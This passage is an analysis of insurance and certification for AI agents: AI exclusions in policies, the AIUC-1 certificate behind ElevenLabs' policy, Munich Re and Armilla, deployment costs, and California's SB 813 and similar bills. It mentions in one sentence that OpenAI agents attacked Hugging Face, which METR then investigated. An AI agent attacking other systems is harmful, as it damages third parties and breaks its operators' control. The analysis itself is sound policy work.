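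An exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley is a bigger threat to the shop. Berkley designed it for professional liability policies and policies that protect directors, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A professional liability policy might otherwise pay when ten thousand customers rely on the same wrong answer. The exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so CSIS warns that a claimant's allegation alone could trigger it. As described, neither ISO's exclusions nor Berkley's makes an exception for certified agents, so a vendor can't use good test results to avoid them.

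It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 records of AI exclusions in state filings by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. One insurer can generate dozens of these records by filing the same form in many states, and a filing only gives the insurer permission to use the exclusion. According to CSIS, AIG has filed an exclusion but said it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

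Reported approval rates vary too. CSIS cites a news report that state regulators approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives an approval rate of just over 41 percent and a refusal rate of less than 1 percent. The two counts probably cover different insurers, and filings still awaiting a decision would lower the second approval rate.

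CSIS also cites a table, originally from the broker Aon, that shows whether eight lines of business insurance cover 14 kinds of AI risk. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of these exclusions don't reflect a loss of cover, because those lines wouldn't cover that kind of loss from any technology. For example, a directors' liability policy doesn't pay for fire damage to a house, whether or not AI caused the fire.

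Other insurers cover AI losses but cap them at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit. If the shop had a $5 million cyber policy with a $250,000 cap on AI losses, it would bear at least $350,000 of a leak that cost $600,000. The model's developer is unlikely to make up the difference. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a vendor that spent $40,000 on the model in that period could recover at most that amount.

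### Policies that name AI

The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. This removes the argument over whether an older policy was meant to include AI, but neither CSIS nor Rosanes reports that CFC tied the change to any certificate.

In October 2024, AXA XL launched an addition to its cyber policy that covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. CSIS suggests this is because the insurer can check the training data and testing of a model its customer controls, but not those of a model the customer rents. The addition would therefore not cover a shop that rents the model for its refund agent, although most businesses use AI this way.

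Testudo, which sells through Lloyd's, takes nearly the opposite approach. It covers businesses that use other companies' AI and turns away the vendors that build it. According to Independent Agent, it also promised its customers they would not have to undergo long audits. Its policy pays when someone else suffers a loss and makes a claim against the shop. If the shop's agent overpays a customer by $500, the customer has no reason to sue, so the shop bears the loss.

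Standalone AI policies have limits from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to a report by The Information that PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* summarises. The $150,000 premium in the refund agent example falls within that range, but the range is so wide that this is little evidence the guess is accurate.

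### The ElevenLabs policy

The best-known case of a certificate leading to cover is ElevenLabs, which sells software for building AI agents that talk to customers by phone or online. In February 2026, it announced a policy based on AIUC-1 certification. ElevenLabs says it was the first company to get such a policy, and Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports this as the company's own claim. Munich Re had already been selling a different kind of AI insurance, which covers AI performance, since 2018.

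| | What the announcement discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories | The number of failures, and the versions and tools tested |
| Insurer | "Leading insurers" | Their names |
| Cover | Agents' actions, such as giving a customer wrong information | The policy wording and exclusions |
| Money | Nothing | The price, limit and deductible |

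TBPN Digest adds that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, but its source is an interview with AIUC's chief executive, which it summarizes, not the policy itself. Joerg Proeve, the consultant to insurers, says Beazley issues AIUC's policies, so Beazley may be the insurer here, though ElevenLabs did not confirm this in its announcement.

The tests averaged about 417 per risk category. Even if the agent passed all 417 in one category and every test was independent, the upper bound on its failure rate under the rule of three would be about 0.7 percent, or about 7,200 failures in a million conversations. ElevenLabs says the results confirmed that its agents were robust, but an underwriter could not set a price from what it published.

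It is also unclear which agents the insurance covers. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. Those customers write their own instructions and connect their own tools. ElevenLabs says that an agent built on its platform is "up to 75%" of the way to certification, so a customer's agent still has to earn its own certificate. One customer obtained a certificate in four weeks for an agent that answers questions about property. The announcement does not specify whether the policy covers an agent without its own certificate, or whether a customer can claim directly from the insurer.

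The limit matters because ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million agents. Suppose one fault affects 1 percent of them and costs each customer $5,000. The total loss would be $150 million, three times the highest limit that AIUC advertises. If all these customers share one limit under the policy, each might recover only a third of its loss.

### AIUC's business and its $50 million ceiling

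AIUC mainly serves young companies that want to sell agents to large businesses. These buyers' security teams want test results, and their lawyers want to know who pays if something goes wrong. AIUC sells a product that addresses both concerns. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, lists ElevenLabs, Cognition and Intercom among AIUC's early customers.

AIUC raised $15 million in launch funding in a round led by Nat Friedman's firm NFDG, and the other investors included Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and co-founder Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer. These connections help explain how a small company recruited so many contributors to its standard. They also give AIUC ties to Anthropic, whose models power many of the agents it might certify.

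Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* attributes the $50 million ceiling to AIUC, and CSIS and Why You Should Join repeat it. AIUC gave no limit in its own launch announcement, *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025). The figure is therefore a marketing claim and doesn't show that any customer has bought that much cover. A buyer should ask what limit its own policy has and whether other customers' claims can use it up.

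### Munich Re and Armilla

Munich Re's aiSure pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed level. The insurer and the customer choose a performance measure beforehand for one use of the system, such as its accuracy or error rate. Unlike with liability insurance, nobody has to sue or prove negligence. Munich Re has covered an AI tool for screening mortgages this way after evaluating the tool. A screening tool does the same narrow task repeatedly, which makes it easier to agree on what counts as an error.

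CSIS explains what triggers a payment but not how Munich Re turns its evaluation into a premium. An invented example shows why the evaluation would have to be very accurate. Suppose the shop checks 10,000 of the refund agent's conversations each month, and the policy pays if more than 20 contain a wrong decision. If the agent's true error rate is 0.1 percent, it will make about 10 errors in a typical month, and the chance of a payment during the year is about 2 percent. If the true rate is 0.15 percent, the chance rises to about 65 percent.

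Munich Re could easily miss that difference beforehand. In a test of 10,000 conversations, an agent with the higher error rate would have a 12 percent chance of making 10 errors or fewer. The insurer could run more tests or set the trigger further above the expected rate. A higher trigger would make the price less sensitive to errors in the test's estimate, but the shop would pay for more of the agent's mistakes.

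This kind of policy is also poorly suited to rare, expensive errors. A single leak of every customer's records would count as one error in 10,000 conversations. It would not trigger a payment even if it cost $600,000, so the shop would still need cyber insurance.

Armilla, a Canadian managing general agent, evaluates AI systems and sells liability cover for them. *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, lists wrong outputs, hallucinations and *model drift* (a decline in a model's performance over time) among the covered risks. CSIS also lists violations of regulations, reports a limit of $25 million per customer, and names the Lloyd's syndicates of Chaucer and Axis Capital as the backers. The CSIS description includes "underperformance" but doesn't give a threshold that triggers payment or a formula that links test scores to the price.

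Proeve argues in Insurance Thought Leadership that test data are no longer independent when the evaluator is also the insurer. This matters less for Munich Re's own prices, because Munich Re pays the claims if it misjudges a system. If Armilla or AIUC misjudges one, the insurers behind them pay most of the claims.

### Four uses of a certificate

The clearest evidence is that certificates are used as a condition of cover. ElevenLabs says AIUC-1 certification made its policy possible, and Why You Should Join reports that AIUC makes riskier vendors fix their systems before they can buy insurance. Here, AIUC is requiring its own certificate for its own insurance. Elsewhere, insurers ask for less. According to CSIS, Beazley's underwriters require applicants to answer questions about AI governance, which a vendor can do without a certificate. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers might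 encourage insurers to require certain standards as a minimum, which implies that this is not yet normal practice.

A certificate could also lead to a **faster application**. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use existing audit reports to speed up underwriting, but they don't present this as current practice. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, so it would delay a vendor that wanted only insurance, but it could save time for one already certified at its customers' request. Comparing the number of days from application to quote with and without an audit report would help measure any time saved.

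The evidence that certification lowers a premium or deductible consists of promises. AIUC announced at its launch that "safer systems are offered better terms", and Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe a system is. Why You Should Join mentions better limits and smaller deductibles. None of these sources gives a percentage, a dollar amount or a quote for the same agent before and after a repair, so they don't document any discount for certifying an AI agent. In cyber insurance, by contrast, Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25 percent for good security.

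If every customer must have a certificate, AIUC may not be able to show that the certificate itself earns a discount, because it has no uncertified customers to compare prices with. It could still show that vendors pay less when their certified agents get better test results. For example, two vendors might sell refund agents that handle the same number of conversations, with testers finding 10 wrong payments per 100,000 conversations for one agent and 40 for the other. If AIUC published both premiums, with names removed, outsiders could see how much the lower error rate reduced the premium.

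Outsiders are unlikely to find these prices in public records. American insurers file many of their standard rates and forms with state regulators, but Lloyd's insurers sell in the United States mostly through the surplus lines market, where these filing rules generally don't apply. An insurer could make a policy conditional on a certificate, or give 30 percent off for one, without the public learning of it. Brokers see quotes from many insurers and could collect evidence of such terms more easily than researchers.

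The remaining use, as **grounds for refusing a claim**, has the least evidence behind it. An insurer might argue that the shop called its agent certified while running a different version, or that the certificate had lapsed before the loss. AIUC and ElevenLabs do not discuss this in their announcements. Courts have given little guidance even on the simpler question of what the AI exclusions mean. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that there was not yet a leading case.

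An ordinary change to the agent's settings could easily cause a dispute. Suppose the shop buys a policy in January for an agent certified with a $100 refund cap, raises the cap to $1,000 in March, and loses $80,000 to fraudulent refunds in June. If the policy makes the certified settings a condition of cover, the insurer may refuse to pay anything. If the certificate only affected the price, the insurer may have to pay the claim, and may then charge more at renewal. The shop should ask the insurer which applies, and get the answer in writing, before it changes the cap.

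## Could certification make it cheaper to decide whether to deploy an agent?

The shop should deploy its refund agent if the expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the risk that remains uninsured. This is the rule in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. Suppose the agent saves $250,000 a year in staff time, and the shop's policy has a $1,000 deductible. The insurer then pays only for the data leak, which has an expected cost of about $60,000, and charges $90,000 with the same 50 percent loading as in the first example. The shop spends $50,000 on controls and bears the $40,000 of small errors itself:

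$250,000 − $90,000 − $50,000 − $40,000 = $70,000 a year

On these figures the shop should deploy, but it has to spend money to find out whether they are right.

### The cost of deciding

The amounts in this table are also invented:

| Cost of reaching a decision | Amount | Could a certificate reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security review, 40 hours at $100 | $4,000 | Yes, if the shop reads the audit report instead of repeating the work |
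| Legal negotiation, 30 hours at $300 | $9,000 | Perhaps, if the contract can refer to a standard |
| Pilot on the shop's own conversations | $15,000 | Only a little, because the vendor's tests used other questions |
| Three months' delay | $17,500 | Yes, if the review was what held things up |
| **Total** | **$45,500** | |

A certificate most directly replaces the security review, which is less than a tenth of the total cost. Cutting the review from 40 hours to 10 saves $3,000, while starting a month earlier is worth about $5,800. Delay also seems to be common. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. The survey doesn't show how many of them a certificate would have reassured.

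The shop can also decide wrongly. If it turns down a good agent, it loses $70,000 a year, perhaps without anyone ever noticing. The losses from approving a bad agent are easier to see.

The fuller version of the rule in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* also counts the costs of administration and of holding capital against bad years. The travel agency in the earlier example had an expected loss of $75,000 and an average loss of $582,000 in the worst 5 percent of years. If capital costs 10 percent of the $582,000 and administration costs $30,000, the total, including the expected loss, is about $163,000, so under this rule an agency that gains $150,000 from automation should not deploy.

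Adding the control from that example lowers the total to about $138,000, even if the control costs $20,000 a year, so deployment becomes worthwhile. Halving the cost of administration instead would lower it to about $148,000, which is also enough. Cheaper reviews could therefore lead to more deployment without making any agent safer.

### Sharing one review among many buyers

Buyers evaluating the same agent repeat much of one another's work. Suppose 200 buyers each consider 20 vendors and spend 40 hours on each, for a total of 160,000 hours. If an auditor instead spends 600 hours on each vendor, and each buyer spends 10 hours per vendor checking that the audit applies to its planned use, the audits take 12,000 hours and the checks take 40,000. The total is then 52,000 hours, about two thirds less.

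The saving depends on buyers trusting the audit enough to skip their own review:

| Buyers that still run the full review as well | Total hours |
|---|---|
| None | 52,000 |
| Half | 132,000 |
| About two thirds | 160,000 |
| All | 212,000 |

Buyers may have good reasons to repeat the work. The certificate may cover a different version of the agent or a different set of tools, or the buyer may not know the auditor. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 firms offering AI assurance in the UK, of which few if any are accredited by the national accreditation body. A buyer that has to investigate the auditor before reading the report saves less time.

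A shared audit also concentrates mistakes. Suppose an agent has a flaw that exposes customer records. A buyer's own review misses it 20 percent of the time, and the auditor, who has more time, misses it 10 percent of the time. If the 200 buyers each do their own review, about 40 approve the agent by mistake and 160 find the flaw. Any of those 160 could tell the vendor, which could then fix the flaw for everyone.

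If all 200 buyers rely on the auditor, the average number of mistaken approvals falls to 20. But this average comes from a one in ten chance that every buyer approves the flawed agent. The contrast would be weaker in practice because many buyers ask similar questions and miss similar flaws, and the 10-hour checks might catch some flaws. If the auditor wrongly fails a good agent, the vendor could lose all 200 customers.

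### When a certificate changes the choice

A certificate is useful for this decision only if its result could change what the shop does. Suppose the shop sees an 80 percent chance that the agent is as good as assumed, and a 20 percent chance that it makes six times as many small errors. In the bad case, those errors cost $240,000 a year and the shop loses $130,000 a year. On average the shop still gains $30,000 a year, so it would deploy the agent without more evidence.

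Now compare two certificates, one based on a strict test and one on a lenient test:

| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good agents that pass | 90% | 90% |
| Share of bad agents that pass | 30% | 80% |
| Average yearly result of deploying an agent that failed | −$57,000 | +$3,000 |
| Best choice after a fail | Refuse | Deploy anyway |
| Value of the result to the shop | $12,600 | Nothing |

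The lenient test provides some information, because bad agents fail it twice as often as good ones, but it is worth nothing to this shop, which would deploy the agent whatever the result. The strict test would also be worth nothing if the agent saved $600,000 a year, because even a bad agent would then be worth deploying.

Buyers rarely learn that an agent has failed certification. A vendor can repair its agent and try again, and a vendor that gives up has no reason to announce the failure. A buyer therefore has to guess whether an uncertified vendor failed, never applied or could not afford the audit.

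### A quote for one deployment

The shop could learn more from an insurance quote than from a pass mark if the underwriter prices the shop's own deployment. Suppose the insurer quotes $90,000 if the agent can open only the order under discussion, and $210,000 if it can search every customer's records. The shop would gain $70,000 a year with the first arrangement and lose $50,000 with the second, though the vendor's certificate could be identical for both.

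A quote expresses such differences in dollars, which the shop can use directly in its calculation. The shop can also ask for quotes with and without a particular control, and buy the control if it costs less than it saves on the premium.

A quote is still a noisy signal. It includes the insurer's expenses and uncertainty, and an insurer that already covers many agents on the same model may charge more for reasons unrelated to this agent. A low quote may mean a safe agent, a low coverage limit or an insurer eager for new customers. Insurers that refuse to quote may just be excluding AI. The shop should get several quotes with the same limit and deductible, and ask each underwriter what evidence changed the price.

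Many companies may not want to pay for such detailed underwriting. Trout and colleagues cite a report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, in which over 90 percent of business leaders wanted cover tailored to generative AI. Over two thirds said they would accept a premium increase of 10 percent or more to get it. If the shop pays $20,000 a year for its other insurance, 10 percent is $2,000, far below the $90,000 in this example. The survey shows interest but doesn't measure how many companies would buy at the price an insurer needs.

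### Certificates and procurement

Companies that sell agents hope that certificates will speed up purchasing. According to Stan, Lovable's certificate and two other announcements all aim to get customers' procurement teams to approve software built with Lovable's product. This is evidence of Lovable's aim. Showing that the certificate speeds up purchasing would require a measured fall in the number of days between a buyer's first enquiry and its approval.

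In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser says buyer demand is the clearest reason for a vendor to seek AIUC-1, and that an early certificate lets the vendor frame the conversation about security. These advantages for the vendor don't necessarily reduce the buyer's work. Zeltser also wants buyers to find out whether the vendor holds ISO 42001, which gives them one more thing to check.

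Trout and colleagues argue that standards reduce the cost of doing business because specialists do work that each underwriter would otherwise repeat. Neither their chapter on standards nor Zeltser's article measures how much time buyers save with an AI certificate or with the older SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The older schemes would be easier to study because buyers have requested them for years. Even if a SOC 2 report shortened the review of the shop's database, the shop would still have to ask what payments someone could persuade the agent to make.

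A simple comparison of certified and uncertified vendors would also mislead. Vendors that can afford certification probably have larger sales teams and better-known products, so buyers might approve them faster anyway. A better study would follow the same vendors before and after certification and compare them with similar vendors that certified later. Researchers should measure the hours the buyer spends as well as the days the purchase takes, because a purchase can go through faster without saving the buyer any work.

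### Fees and small vendors

Certification costs include the auditor's fee, the technical tests and the vendor's staff time. AIUC-1 certificates last a year, so much of this cost recurs. Suppose certification costs $80,000 a year. A vendor with 200 customers spends $400 per customer, while a vendor with five spends $16,000. Each of those five customers could do its own 40-hour review for $4,000.

In the shared-review example, each buyer saves 30 hours, so a 600-hour audit saves time overall only if the vendor has more than 20 buyers. Requiring every vendor to be certified could therefore drive out small vendors with good agents, leaving buyers with fewer choices and perhaps higher prices. Small vendors could lower the cost of certification by reusing evidence from the platform they build their agents on.

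Deep investigations can cost much more. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid model usage), which OpenAI supplied free. The incident was unusually large, so this figure is a poor guide to the price of certifying a refund agent. The free credits show how an outside assessor can come to depend on the company it assesses, even without charging a fee.

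### Standards and the duty of care

Legal negotiation is expensive partly because nobody knows what a court would expect of a company that deploys an agent. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. Trout and colleagues argue that a widely used standard can help the court decide by showing judges and juries which precautions a reasonable company would have considered. If the standard calls for a filter against malicious instructions and the company has none, a customer's lawyer can use the standard against the company, and probably will.

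A certificate rarely settles a negligence case in the United States. Trout and colleagues expect US courts to keep weighing the facts with the *Hand formula*, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the earlier example, a filter reduced the expected cost of a leak from $60,000 to $9,000 a year. If that harm falls on customers and the filter costs $15,000, the shop would be negligent not to install it. A certificate changes neither the filter's cost nor the harm it prevents, although the audit's records may help the shop prove that it installed the filter.

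Trout and colleagues also expect courts to rely on NIST's AI framework more than on ISO 42001. They point to cybersecurity cases, where courts rarely cite ISO 27001 and more often use NIST's free, government-issued framework. A certified vendor might therefore help its lawyers by recording how each control maps to NIST's advice.

Some claims over the refund agent would not depend on how careful the shop was. If a court holds that the agent had apparent authority to promise a refund, the shop will probably have to pay however carefully it tested the agent. To reduce these losses, the shop would need the agent to make fewer false promises, not just a better legal defence.

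### Bills for independent verification organisations

Several American legislatures have considered giving certificates more legal weight. Under these proposals, a government would approve *independent verification organisations* (IVOs) to check AI products. In the version Trout and colleagues describe, the developer or deployer of a product that passes would be presumed to have met its duty of care. One of Trout's co-authors works for Fathom, the non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model.

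California's SB 813 began close to that version. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the May 2025 draft gave certified developers a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, meaning a court would have assumed they had been careful unless the other side proved otherwise. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described the bill as offering some protection from liability in exchange for voluntary certification, and reported that it had stalled that year.

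Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker version on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit against a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The shop could show a judge its audit, but the judge could still find the shop negligent. Failing to follow such a standard also does not create liability by itself.

The law defines AI broadly, and its section on lawsuits covers anyone who uses an AI system, so it could apply to a refund agent, even though most descriptions of the law focus on the most advanced models. Under its conflict-of-interest rules, an IVO may charge the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. If AIUC applied to become an IVO, the state might have to decide whether commission on insurance that only certified vendors can buy breaks this rule.

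The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, so vendors may have to wait more than a year for an approved IVO. Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, on the same day as McNerney's bill, according to CIO Dive.

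The table shows where this and similar measures stood in late 2026:

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed in September | Approved IVOs; courts may consider audits |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September | Only registered auditors may offer AI audits |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed by the legislature | Pilot with up to five IVOs; verification helps as evidence in civil cases |
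| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Yearly outside audits of developers of the most advanced models |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | A study of whether to license IVOs |
| Ohio draft bill | Under discussion in committee | Rebuttable presumption for verified developers |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, not yet law | A market of independent verifiers for the most advanced models |

The details for Illinois, Virginia and the California register come from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws. Fathom describes the Connecticut pilot, and Fathom (2026) describes the federal bill. The Ohio details come from Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, which is a weaker source. According to that summary, a witness expected business customers to be among the first to use the scheme, because schools and healthcare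 purchasers might prefer verified vendors.

Few of these measures would help the shop soon. The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks from the model's developer, not wrong refunds. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* defines the state's study as covering standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, which would leave out a false promise about money.

A presumption of reasonable care would reduce legal uncertainty more than California's final law does, but it would also make a bad test more harmful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are notoriously hard to build. If a vendor passed a weak test, injured customers would have to overcome the presumption to recover anything for negligence. Trout and colleagues also warn that a legislature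 could lock in a standard that is premature, slow to change or easy to game.

### AIUC's $200 billion estimate

AIUC, which sells both certificates and insurance, estimates that about $200 billion of US GDP depends on insurers playing their part in the adoption of AI. Trout and colleagues explain the calculation in a footnote:

1. US GDP grows from $30 trillion by 2 percent a year, reaching $36.57 trillion after ten years.
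2. AI adds 5.4 percent, a figure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). This is worth $1.97 trillion.
3. The United States scores 0.77 out of 1 on the IMF's index of readiness for AI. AIUC lowers the score to 0.71 in one scenario and raises it to 0.79 in another.
4. AIUC changes the gain from AI in proportion to the score. The gain falls by $154 billion in the first scenario and rises by $51 billion in the second, a difference of $205 billion.

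The $205 billion is the difference in GDP in the tenth year alone. If the difference grew evenly from zero, the total over ten years would be about $1.1 trillion. Three quarters of the $205 billion comes from the scenario in which readiness falls below its present level. Compared with the IMF's forecast, better insurance would add only $51 billion.

The proportional step is reasonable as a rough approximation. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), scales the productivity gain from AI by the same index. But its estimates of the gain in US GDP range from 1.9 to 5.6 percent, depending on how much AI raises productivity. With 1.9 percent, AIUC's method gives about $72 billion instead of $205 billion.

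The larger problem is attributing the change in readiness to insurance. The index is a simple average of four parts, and AIUC assigns the whole change to one of them, regulation and ethics. To move the index by 0.08, that part would have to move by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIUC chose that part because it believes insurers can act as private regulators, but it does not measure how far insurance would move the score.

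The result depends heavily on that assumption:

| Change in the regulation and ethics score | AI adds 5.4% to GDP | AI adds 1.9% to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32, as AIUC assumes | $205 billion | $72 billion |
| 0.05 | $32 billion | $11 billion |

Cerutti and colleagues also acknowledge that their model leaves out the organisational and managerial complexities that often determine how companies use AI. Security reviews, contracts and certificates are examples, so the model is poorly suited to estimating their cost to the economy.

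Researchers could make a more direct estimate by measuring how many companies are waiting for approval to deploy an agent, how long they wait, and how much each loses per month. If every company lost $5,800 a month, as the shop does, about 35 million would have to start a month earlier to gain $205 billion in a year. Larger companies have more at stake, so fewer would be needed, and researchers could estimate the number from purchasing records instead of a national readiness score.
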